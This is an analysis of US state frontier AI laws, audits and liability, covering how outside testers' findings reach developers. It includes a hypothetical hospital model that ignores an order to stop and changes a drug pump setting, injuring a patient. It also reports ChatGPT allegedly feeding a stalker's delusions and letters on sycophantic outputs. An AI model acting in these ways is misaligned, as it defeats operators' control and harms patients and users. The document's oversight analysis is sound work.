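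Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Evidence from an affected company would then be much more likely to concern a serious incident. The proposal would not help someone who found that a model gave dangerous biological advice.

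In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An order to agencies cannot by itself change the definitions in SB 53. The attorney general also opened an investigation into the attack, and California sued OpenAI in November.

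### Reporting to the state

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The Act sets no conditions about expertise, employment or residence, so a volunteer tester can use it as well as a professor. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the secure online portal, which accepts reports in confidence. Under the Act, the reporting mechanism must include:

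- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The second item will exclude most external findings. Someone who has discovered a dangerous capability but knows of no resulting harm cannot give the date of an incident or honestly explain why the finding qualifies as one. They could still describe the danger, and a conscientious official might pass it on, but the channel was designed for reporting incidents.

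According to CounselStack's copy of the codified law, the office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review reports from the public, so a public report may go unread even if it describes a real disaster. The office need not acknowledge a public report, tell the sender what happened or forward it to the developer. The attorney general or the office may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

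Reports held by the state are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption is sensible for a report containing instructions for a weapon, but it covers every incident report, whether or not it contains anything dangerous. SB 53 does not stop outsiders from publishing their own findings.

The first official account of how people have used the channel is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. There is little evidence from the first year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If developers have filed no reports, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or developers may not have reported them. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reports are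 confidential.

The annual summary will only partly help. The office must send the legislature and governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The non-profit news organisation CalMatters (2025) points out that readers will not learn which models were involved. The summary need not even count public reports that the office chose not to review. California could fix this omission by also publishing how many reports the public sent and how many the office examined.

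New York's channel will work in almost the same way, including the optional review of public reports. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028 and may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss outside findings that were not incidents. The office can also charge large developers for its running costs, which should help it hire people who can judge technical evidence.

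Unlike California's office, the New York office may also write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, propose that large developers publish how many credible outside warnings they received and what they did about them. Developers might object that this went beyond the Act, but the power expressly covers information that would promote safety and transparency. The office has discretion over whether to use it.

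### Contacting the developer

When a frontier developer launches a new model, both laws require it to publish a way for a natural person to communicate with the developer. A web form would probably be enough. Neither law requires anyone to read the messages. New York's registered contacts do not give outsiders another route, because the state keeps their details private and they handle only official inquiries.

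California requires large developers to let employees who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously, and to update those who report each month on the investigation and any action taken. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act.

An outsider's evidence could supply that belief. If testers persuade a safety employee that their results are sound, the employee can submit them through the internal channel, and the company must update the employee on its progress every month. At least once a quarter, the company must also share such disclosures and its responses with its directors and officers, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. Testers need a sympathetic employee for this to work, and have no right to the updates themselves. New York's amended Act has no equivalent,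 but California's rule shows that lawmakers thought it practical for a developer to investigate safety warnings and report back monthly.

### Holding developers to their own frameworks

A large developer in either state must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. If the developer fails to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty. A voluntary promise therefore becomes legally enforceable when the developer puts it in the framework.

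The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and identifies incidents, but not how it handles outside reports. California's statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* overstates this requirement when it says that frameworks must include independent assessments. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects, which should make vague answers harder to defend.

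The effect of an outside finding thus depends on the developer's exact words. The promises in this table are invented to show the difference.

| Promise in the framework | What an outsider's evidence could set in motion |
|---|---|
| "We value the work of external researchers" | Nothing definite enough to enforce |
| "We consider credible external evidence when we assess risk" | A duty to assess, with no deadline |
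| "We examine every credible warning within 30 days and answer the sender" | Duties to assess and explain |
| "If our tests show that a model can do X, we add safeguard Y" | Nothing, until the developer's own tests show it |
| "We do not release a model that can do X without safeguard Y" | A duty to correct, if the model can do X and lacks the safeguard |

Of the last two promises, only the second depends on what the model can actually do. A developer that ties its safeguards to its own test results can avoid acting on outside evidence unless it also promises to repeat its tests when someone challenges them.

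A developer could also adopt as its own the commitment in the EU's Code of Practice to reassess a model when new evidence undermines its safety case. California's attorney general could then enforce that commitment in court, even though the Code itself is voluntary.

Both laws also forbid any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

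An outside finding can remove that protection for later statements. Suppose a developer tests its model carefully and announces in January that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons. In February, outside testers send the developer strong evidence that it does. The January statement was probably lawful, because the developer reasonably believed it. If the developer repeats the statement in March without looking at the evidence, it will struggle to show that doing so was reasonable. Neither law expressly requires the developer to correct the January announcement, so it could avoid the problem by saying nothing more. A prosecutor might argue that leaving the claim on a website amounts to repeating it, but the laws do not settle this.

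This arrangement is weak because the developer writes the promises. It can leave out any mention of outsiders, and the threat of a penalty for breaking a promise gives it a reason to do so. It can also weaken a promise later without the state's permission, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that received an awkward finding on 1 March could delete the relevant promise on 5 March and tell the public as late as 4 April.

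The required justification has some value because it gives journalists and researchers a dated explanation to compare with the finding, and a misleading explanation could itself break the law. Deleting a promise also should not excuse an earlier breach. Revisions can also strengthen safety rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its rules because of the Hugging Face attack.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Good outside evidence is therefore more valuable. Testers who think a developer has broken its framework should write to the attorney general, who does not have to reply or sue. The letter should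 quote the promise, give the date the testers read it and include a saved copy.

### The three sample findings

Neither law covers Sample A, the wrong answers about voting, although both bind the largest chatbot developers. A voter who misses a deadline suffers a real loss, but not death, serious injury or property damage. The ban on false statements does not apply either, because it concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. If a developer promised election safeguards like ChatGPT's in a blog post, neither law would make that promise enforceable.

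SB 53 does not help the academic in sample B, for two reasons. The company that sells the hiring tool has probably not trained a frontier model, and buying access to someone else's model does not make it a frontier developer. Discrimination is also not a catastrophic risk under the law, regardless of how many women the tool rejects. Critics have complained that SB 53 omits disinformation, sexism and racism, according to CalMatters, though lawmakers may have had good reason to keep discrimination out of a law about disasters.

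Sample C involves expert-level help with a biological weapon, the first item on both laws' lists of catastrophic risks. But because nobody has been hurt, it is not a critical safety incident, and the developer does not have to report it.

The outcome then depends on the wording of the developer's published framework. Suppose the developer promised in it not to release a model with this capability without certain safeguards, and the testers show in February 2027 that the public model has the capability and lacks the safeguards. The developer is violating its framework, whether or not it knew. It will probably reply that the model only repeats public information, which the definition of catastrophic risk excludes. The testers could answer with the same kind of uplift study that would support their case under the AI Act.

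If the testers are right, the developer must correct the fault, because it is legally required to comply with its framework. However, the enforcement clauses provide for money penalties but mention no order to repair or withdraw a model. A developer could pay $1 million and leave the fault in place, although it would risk further penalties and bad publicity. If the framework contains no relevant promise, neither Act requires the developer to do anything about the finding.

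### The case for transparency first

Supporters argue that lawmakers do not yet know enough to prescribe safeguards. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that regulating early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, because companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

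Developers disclosed little voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. He also said the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law's narrow design, also warns that reporting could become a formality, since large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models even when nothing has changed. Critics want more than disclosure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 could have led to mandatory audits and obliged companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little,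 not enough".

The supporters' argument is a good reason to let developers choose their safeguards, but not to let them ignore outside evidence. If the law is meant to gather evidence about dangerous models, it makes little sense to collect developers' own summaries every quarter while leaving outsiders' reports to an official who might not read them.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state can revise part of SB 53 each year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invites public comments. But the law directs the department to review only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes most external findings, so changing that definition will require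 the legislature to act unless a federal law displaces SB 53 first.

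## Independent audits of AI developers in Illinois and California

California and New York rely on journalists, whistleblowers and prosecutors to discover whether a frontier developer is keeping its safety promises. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor to check this every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Two months later, California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

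An auditor can read internal records that a volunteer tester never sees, so a developer will find the auditor's conclusions harder to dismiss. However, none of these laws requires the developer to follow an auditor's advice or explain why it hasn't.

### Who must have an audit, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same way as the California and New York laws. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies the act covers.

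The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a frontier AI framework and to have an audit start a year later. If a company first qualifies as a large developer after that, the audit duty applies to it 90 days after it qualifies.

A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit in January 2028 would cover only a few weeks of compliance. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 might have nothing to publish until well into 2029.

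### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act. This section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the developer must follow its own framework, the auditor has to check the promises in it as well as the statute's requirements.

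The text of the Act does not require the audit to cover compliance with the whole Act, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it that way. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them directly. But a developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer did what it described.

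The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether it is safe.

### Independence and access

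Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

Illinois's rules for auditors are looser than those in the EU's Digital Services Act, because they do not explicitly bar firms that have recently sold the developer other services or limit how long a firm can audit the same developer. A consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the Illinois Act does not define the term. Developers can also replace an auditor after a critical report, as X did in Europe.

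The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect trade secrets or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for a file about biological weapons, but they could make a long audit very difficult if a developer applied them to every document. The Act gives auditors no procedure for contesting restrictions they consider excessive.

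It is also unclear whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to query the model to check a claim about a safeguard. The developer could reply that its test records are enough.

### What the public and the state receive

Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a short overview of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe in general terms what it removed and why.

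Even if state officials ask to see the report, the developer only has to provide a redacted version. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted report on request, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. However, the Illinois Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

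### No duty to follow or answer recommendations

If the auditor finds a material deviation, its report must include "any recommendations" for improving the developer's compliance. The developer must publish those recommendations, subject to redactions, but it does not have to implement them or explain a refusal. The penalty clause covers a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, but not one that ignores its auditor's recommendations.

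The Digital Services Act requires companies to answer each audit recommendation in writing. Illinois has no such requirement, so X would not have had to provide even the paragraph it repeated in its answers to its first auditor.

The auditor's report must include the rationale for each deviation, which is the closest thing to a duty to explain. The auditor will presumably ask the developer for the rationale, so the public may learn why the company broke a rule. But the rationale explains only past conduct, not what the developer intends to do next.

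A developer that ignores an auditor's recommendation may still be breaking the law. If a framework promises monthly security tests and the auditor finds that the developer ran only four in a year, the auditor might recommend appointing someone to schedule them. The developer can refuse, but it must still run the tests every month, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer could also amend the framework to promise four tests a year, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

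Audit findings may be useful to prosecutors even when a company refuses to act on them. Cooley warns developers that an audit could guide regulators and become evidence in court, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gives an older example, a 1980s audit of American Airlines' booking software, which other airlines also used. The audit found that the software put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. Regulations were needed to deal with the bias.

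### How a developer could pass with a finding unanswered

In sample C, outside testers show that a frontier model gives serious help towards a biological weapon. Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to run its own biology test before each release, and to add a special filter if the model scores above 60. The model scores 48, and the developer releases it in February 2028 without the filter. In April, the testers send the company a careful study showing that the model helps novices far more than the company's test suggested. The company has not replied when the auditor arrives in the autumn.

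| What the auditor checks | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a framework covering every required subject? | It did | Complies |
| Did it run the promised test before release? | It did, and recorded a score of 48 | Complies |
| Did it add the safeguards it had promised for that score? | It had promised none below 60 | Complies |
| Did it answer the outside testers? | It did not, but neither the Act nor the framework requires it to | Outside the audit |

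The auditor can truthfully report that the developer has substantially complied even though the developer's test failed to detect that the model is dangerous, because the audit would reveal that a test was skipped but not that it was poor.

The audit would be much more useful to the testers if the framework in the example promised to examine credible outside evidence within 30 days, because the auditor could then look for a record that someone had done so. Testers cannot see that record themselves, and under the California and New York laws they would have to hope that a whistleblower or prosecutor took an interest. The Illinois audit therefore makes a promise to outsiders more valuable, if a developer is willing to make one.

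The ban on misleading statements could also make the study relevant to the audit, if the developer later announced that its model gave no serious help with biological weapons. But an auditor who did not know about the study might miss the problem. The testers should also send the study to the auditor, but they may not know who that is, because the developer does not have to name its auditor before the report comes out. The auditor also has no explicit duty to read unsolicited evidence or consult outsiders.

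The audit is also due once a year, regardless of what anyone has found. Some well-known checks on AI systems began with an outside finding. The California committee cites Twitter's automatic image-cropping tool, which users noticed in 2020 favoured white faces over Black ones. The company later confirmed the problem. Illinois could have required a new audit when a developer received strong evidence that its last risk assessment was wrong, but the Act does not.

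### Outside evidence and the 72-hour deadline

The Act helps outsiders more once a critical safety incident has occurred. A frontier developer must report the incident to the state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it occurred. As in New York, an outsider can supply those facts.

Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to manage equipment. The model ignores an order to stop, changes the settings on a drug pump and injures a patient. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, the hospital's engineers send the developer the logs, which show each command and the model's response. If those logs support a reasonable belief that the developer lost control of the model, the developer must file its report by 3 p.m. on Friday. The developer might argue that the hospital gave the model bad instructions, so the engineers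 should include those instructions too.

The hospital can also report directly to the state, but as in California and New York, officials don't have to review reports from the public. The hospital should therefore write to the developer even if it has already told the state, because the 72 hours start with the message to the developer.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. A news report carried by the California State Senate (2026) describes them as the infrastructure for a voluntary system of third-party review. Although the reviews are voluntary, AB 1405 will bind the reviewers.

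| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it mainly bind? | Large frontier developers | Auditors | A state agency, and auditors who seek a special designation |
| Key date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Must anyone publish the results? | Yes, with redactions | No | No |
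| Must the developer act on the results or answer them? | No | No | No |

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A developer that paid for a check on its compliance with SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, would have to use a registered auditor. The auditor must give the client a report that includes:

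- the scope, aims and results of the audit, with the supporting evidence;
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, "if appropriate";
- whether the company has followed its own safety rules, where these are within the audit's scope;
- any gaps in what the auditor could see or assess.

The last item would be useful in Illinois too, because it would show whether a developer's security restrictions had kept important evidence from the auditor. In California, though, only the client is entitled to the report, so an academic whose finding had led an auditor to identify a deficiency might never learn that it had.

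AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois Act. Auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who was employed by the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in that job during that time. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state may investigate, remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of some of these rules.

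The registration rule could cause trouble for campaign groups. A volunteer who tests a public chatbot's answers should be safe, because they are not examining internal controls. But if a non-profit used leaked documents to assess whether a developer had complied with SB 53, the developer might accuse it of conducting an audit without registering, because the ban is not limited to paid work. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which suggests that lawmakers did not have independent critics in mind. The state agency can adopt regulations before 2029 and should use them to clarify that independent critics do not need to register.

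SB 813 creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state recognises them as expert in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing how to measure them. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by January 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each organisation must report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding, but it does not have to disclose what it found in a client's model.

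### What California's lawmakers dropped

An early version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. According to the California committee, lawmakers removed this requirement, along with audit requirements in bills on health care AI and companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. In July 2026, the committee wrote that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

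Lawmakers have continued to pursue audit requirements for companion chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* (2026) describes two bills that would require chatbot operators to have annual audits. The Assembly passed one on 31 August 2026 and returned it to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

SB 813 changed even more. Under the first version, recorded in the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "powerful affirmative defense". It would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but an outsider's later discovery of a fault would not by itself have removed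 the protection.

The final law offers no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore cite an audit as evidence that it was careful, and the injured person can reply that the auditor never examined the fault in question.

A later draft would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and an advanced one for safety. The advanced standard would have covered foreseeable misuse and the adequacy of a developer's safeguards, which the Illinois audit leaves out. Independent experts could have submitted proposals for the commission to evaluate. The final law has working groups instead of a commission.

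Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405's rule against auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier draft banned this for 12 months after an audit, but the final ban applies only while the person is working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report in the hope of a well-paid job at the AI company, then apply as soon as the audit ends.

### The argument over compulsory audits

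The main argument for the Illinois law is that developers should not be the only judges of their own compliance. "We're in a situation where the AI companies grade their own homework," Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI Project says in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The California committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law will bind, publicly backed it.

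The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations objected to audit requirements in California, arguing that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The committee thought this might explain why audit requirements kept failing. AB 1405 and SB 813 address part of the problem. California is thus trying to develop the auditing profession before requiring anyone to hire auditors, while Illinois has set its deadline first and left auditors to develop suitable standards.

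The shortage of standards is a much better argument against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe than against the audit Illinois has adopted. Experts disagree about how to measure whether a model could help to make a weapon, but an auditor doesn't have to settle that question to check whether a company ran a promised test or whether the right person approved a release. The shortage does explain why the Illinois audit covers so little of what outside testers care about.

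TechNet also warned that developers could face incompatible rules in different states, and cited separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. The Illinois Act partly addresses this problem by allowing a developer to follow an equivalent federal law instead, if Congress passes one that also requires independent audits. The Act has no similar provision for audits under another state's law.

The risk that auditors will go easy on the companies that pay them is harder to address. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so an audit firm that loses one client may struggle to find another. Illinois lets the developer choose the auditor, has no licensing system for auditors and sets no penalty for careless work. AB 1405's rules would help, but developers would still pay their auditors.

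Anthropic has proposed a more demanding system, which the California committee quotes at length. The government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models, could question the company, and would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's main claims about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay, arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests.

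An evaluator with that access could have repeated the testers' study in sample C and told the public that the developer's score of 48 was misleading. Illinois could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by requiring auditors to consider credible outside evidence and developers to respond in writing to the auditors' recommendations.

### Samples A and B

The Illinois Act does not cover wrong answers about voting or a biased hiring tool, because neither meets the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The California laws are not limited to catastrophic risks. The company that sells the hiring tool in sample B could commission an audit of the controls it uses to comply with the state's discrimination law, and the auditor would have to suggest remedies for any deficiency, where appropriate. A chatbot company could ask an independent verification organisation to measure how often its product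 misinforms voters. Both steps are voluntary, so the researchers who found the fault cannot force the company to take them.

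## Lawsuits and liability: what changes once a developer has been told

The frontier AI laws set out in advance what developers must publish, report or have checked. Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred, when an injured person sues and a court decides whether the developer should have prevented it. An outsider's warning can then be important evidence of what the developer knew. This gives the developer a financial reason to act on the warning but creates no duty to the person who sent it.

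### How a warning changes a negligence case

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm it should have foreseen. Lawyers say the company had "notice" of a danger if it knew or should have known about it. An outsider's dated email with evidence attached can help prove notice.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is lower than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

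B < P × L

Suppose a safety filter would cost a developer $1 million a year, and an accident would cause $100 million of harm. After careful testing, the developer estimates the chance of an accident at one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so leaving the filter out is reasonable. Outsiders then send the developer good evidence that the real chance is one in 20. The expected loss rises to $5 million a year, and leaving the filter out now looks negligent, although the product has not changed. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but they weigh the same factors.

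A warning helps a plaintiff only if it is credible and concerns the danger that later caused the harm. If a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug, a study of its dosage errors would help the patient's case far more than a general complaint that the chatbot is unsafe.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger, and in the US the duty to warn can arise after a sale. Under the Restatement, the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would. But the seller generally has no duty to recall the product unless a law or regulator requires it. In California, however, a jury can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a dangerous product.

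Punitive damages come on top of compensation and are much harder to win. In California, the injured person needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or oppression. Malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, someone senior must generally have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A warning that only a support worker read might therefore prove negligence without justifying punitive damages.

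The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a collision. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, partly because the company had sold the car even though its own crash tests had revealed the weakness. Convincing tests by outsiders could also support punitive damages, if senior managers saw them.

| Claim | What a prior outside warning can add |
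|---|---|
| Negligence | Evidence that the harm was foreseeable |
| Failure to warn | A date by which the company knew of the danger |
| Punitive damages | Evidence of conscious disregard, if senior staff saw the warning |
| Deceptive advertising | Evidence that a safety claim was false, or that the company knew it was |

The tester who sent the warning usually has no claim of their own, because an unanswered email has not injured them. A company can also examine the evidence, find good reasons to disagree and leave the product unchanged, but it risks a court later deciding that its reasons were poor.

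### Jane Doe's warning to OpenAI

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. She says OpenAI deactivated his account, then decided this was a mistake and restored it, although his chats named people he was targeting. She says she warned the company nearly two months later, on 13 November 2025, in a "Notice of Abuse" that identified him as her stalker and asked for help.

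Police eventually arrested the man, who faced four felony counts over bomb threats and an armed assault, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Doe sued in April 2026 for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. She is also seeking punitive damages.

Her notice matters mainly for harm that came after it. For earlier harm, she has to rely on what OpenAI knew when it restored the user's account. If what she says is accurate, that evidence is strong too, because the company had already reviewed this user and made a decision about him.

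On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer order, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The emergency order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The court had set no trial date when Doe applied for the order, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026).

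The order also raises a problem for any law that would force companies to act on outside warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that the user was not a party to the case and could not defend his own right to speak, and asks whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. An innocent person could lose their account because of a false report, so it makes sense to require a company to investigate a warning before acting on it.

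OpenAI is in a stronger position when nobody has warned it. It has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue against Doe that it could not have known.

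Many other private suits over ChatGPT are now proceeding together in California (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A ruling there on what OpenAI should have foreseen could affect many claimants at once.

### Whether it pays not to know

If warnings make a company easier to sue, its lawyers may want it to receive fewer. It could close its reporting inbox, exclude awkward subjects from its bounty programme or tell staff not to discuss outside studies in writing. Many AI vendors already refuse reports of jailbreaks or false answers, though perhaps for technical reasons.

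A company can be liable in negligence for dangers it should have known about, even if it didn't know about them. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products. By that standard, a developer would gain little by ignoring a published study of its model, especially one that the press had covered.

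If someone sends a finding by private email and the developer has no inbox for reports, an injured person would have to show that a reasonable company would have had one. They could point to competitors that accept such reports, but the developer might answer that its own testing was adequate.

Ignorance is more useful against punitive damages, since a company can hardly have consciously disregarded a danger it was unaware of. But courts can treat extreme avoidance as knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects a serious fault and orders staff to delete testers' emails unread might meet that test, but a company that never set up an inbox probably would not.

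The law therefore deals better with active avoidance than with neglect. A statutory duty to receive and assess reports would remove much of the advantage of neglect, because a company without an inbox for reports would be breaking the law even if no one was hurt.

US courts generally do not let an injured person use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it, so companies have less reason to fear that fixing a fault will look like an admission. Fixing the fault before anyone is hurt is better still, since it may prevent a lawsuit.

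### False promises and unfair practices

Consumer-protection law can apply earlier than negligence law because government lawyers don't always have to wait for an injury. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

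An outsider's test can show directly that a company's claim is false. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing had put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53 per cent. The resulting order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence, but did not require it to make the tool more accurate. A company under such an order can usually comply by promising less.

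Anyone can send the FTC evidence, but the agency decides whether to use it. In its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI's products, including custom versions of ChatGPT. EPIC's detailed complaint did not oblige the FTC to bring a case or OpenAI to reply.

US state attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote jointly to leading AI companies about chatbots having sexualised conversations with children. In December, 42 wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. They asked for independent audits, and for outside experts to be allowed to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

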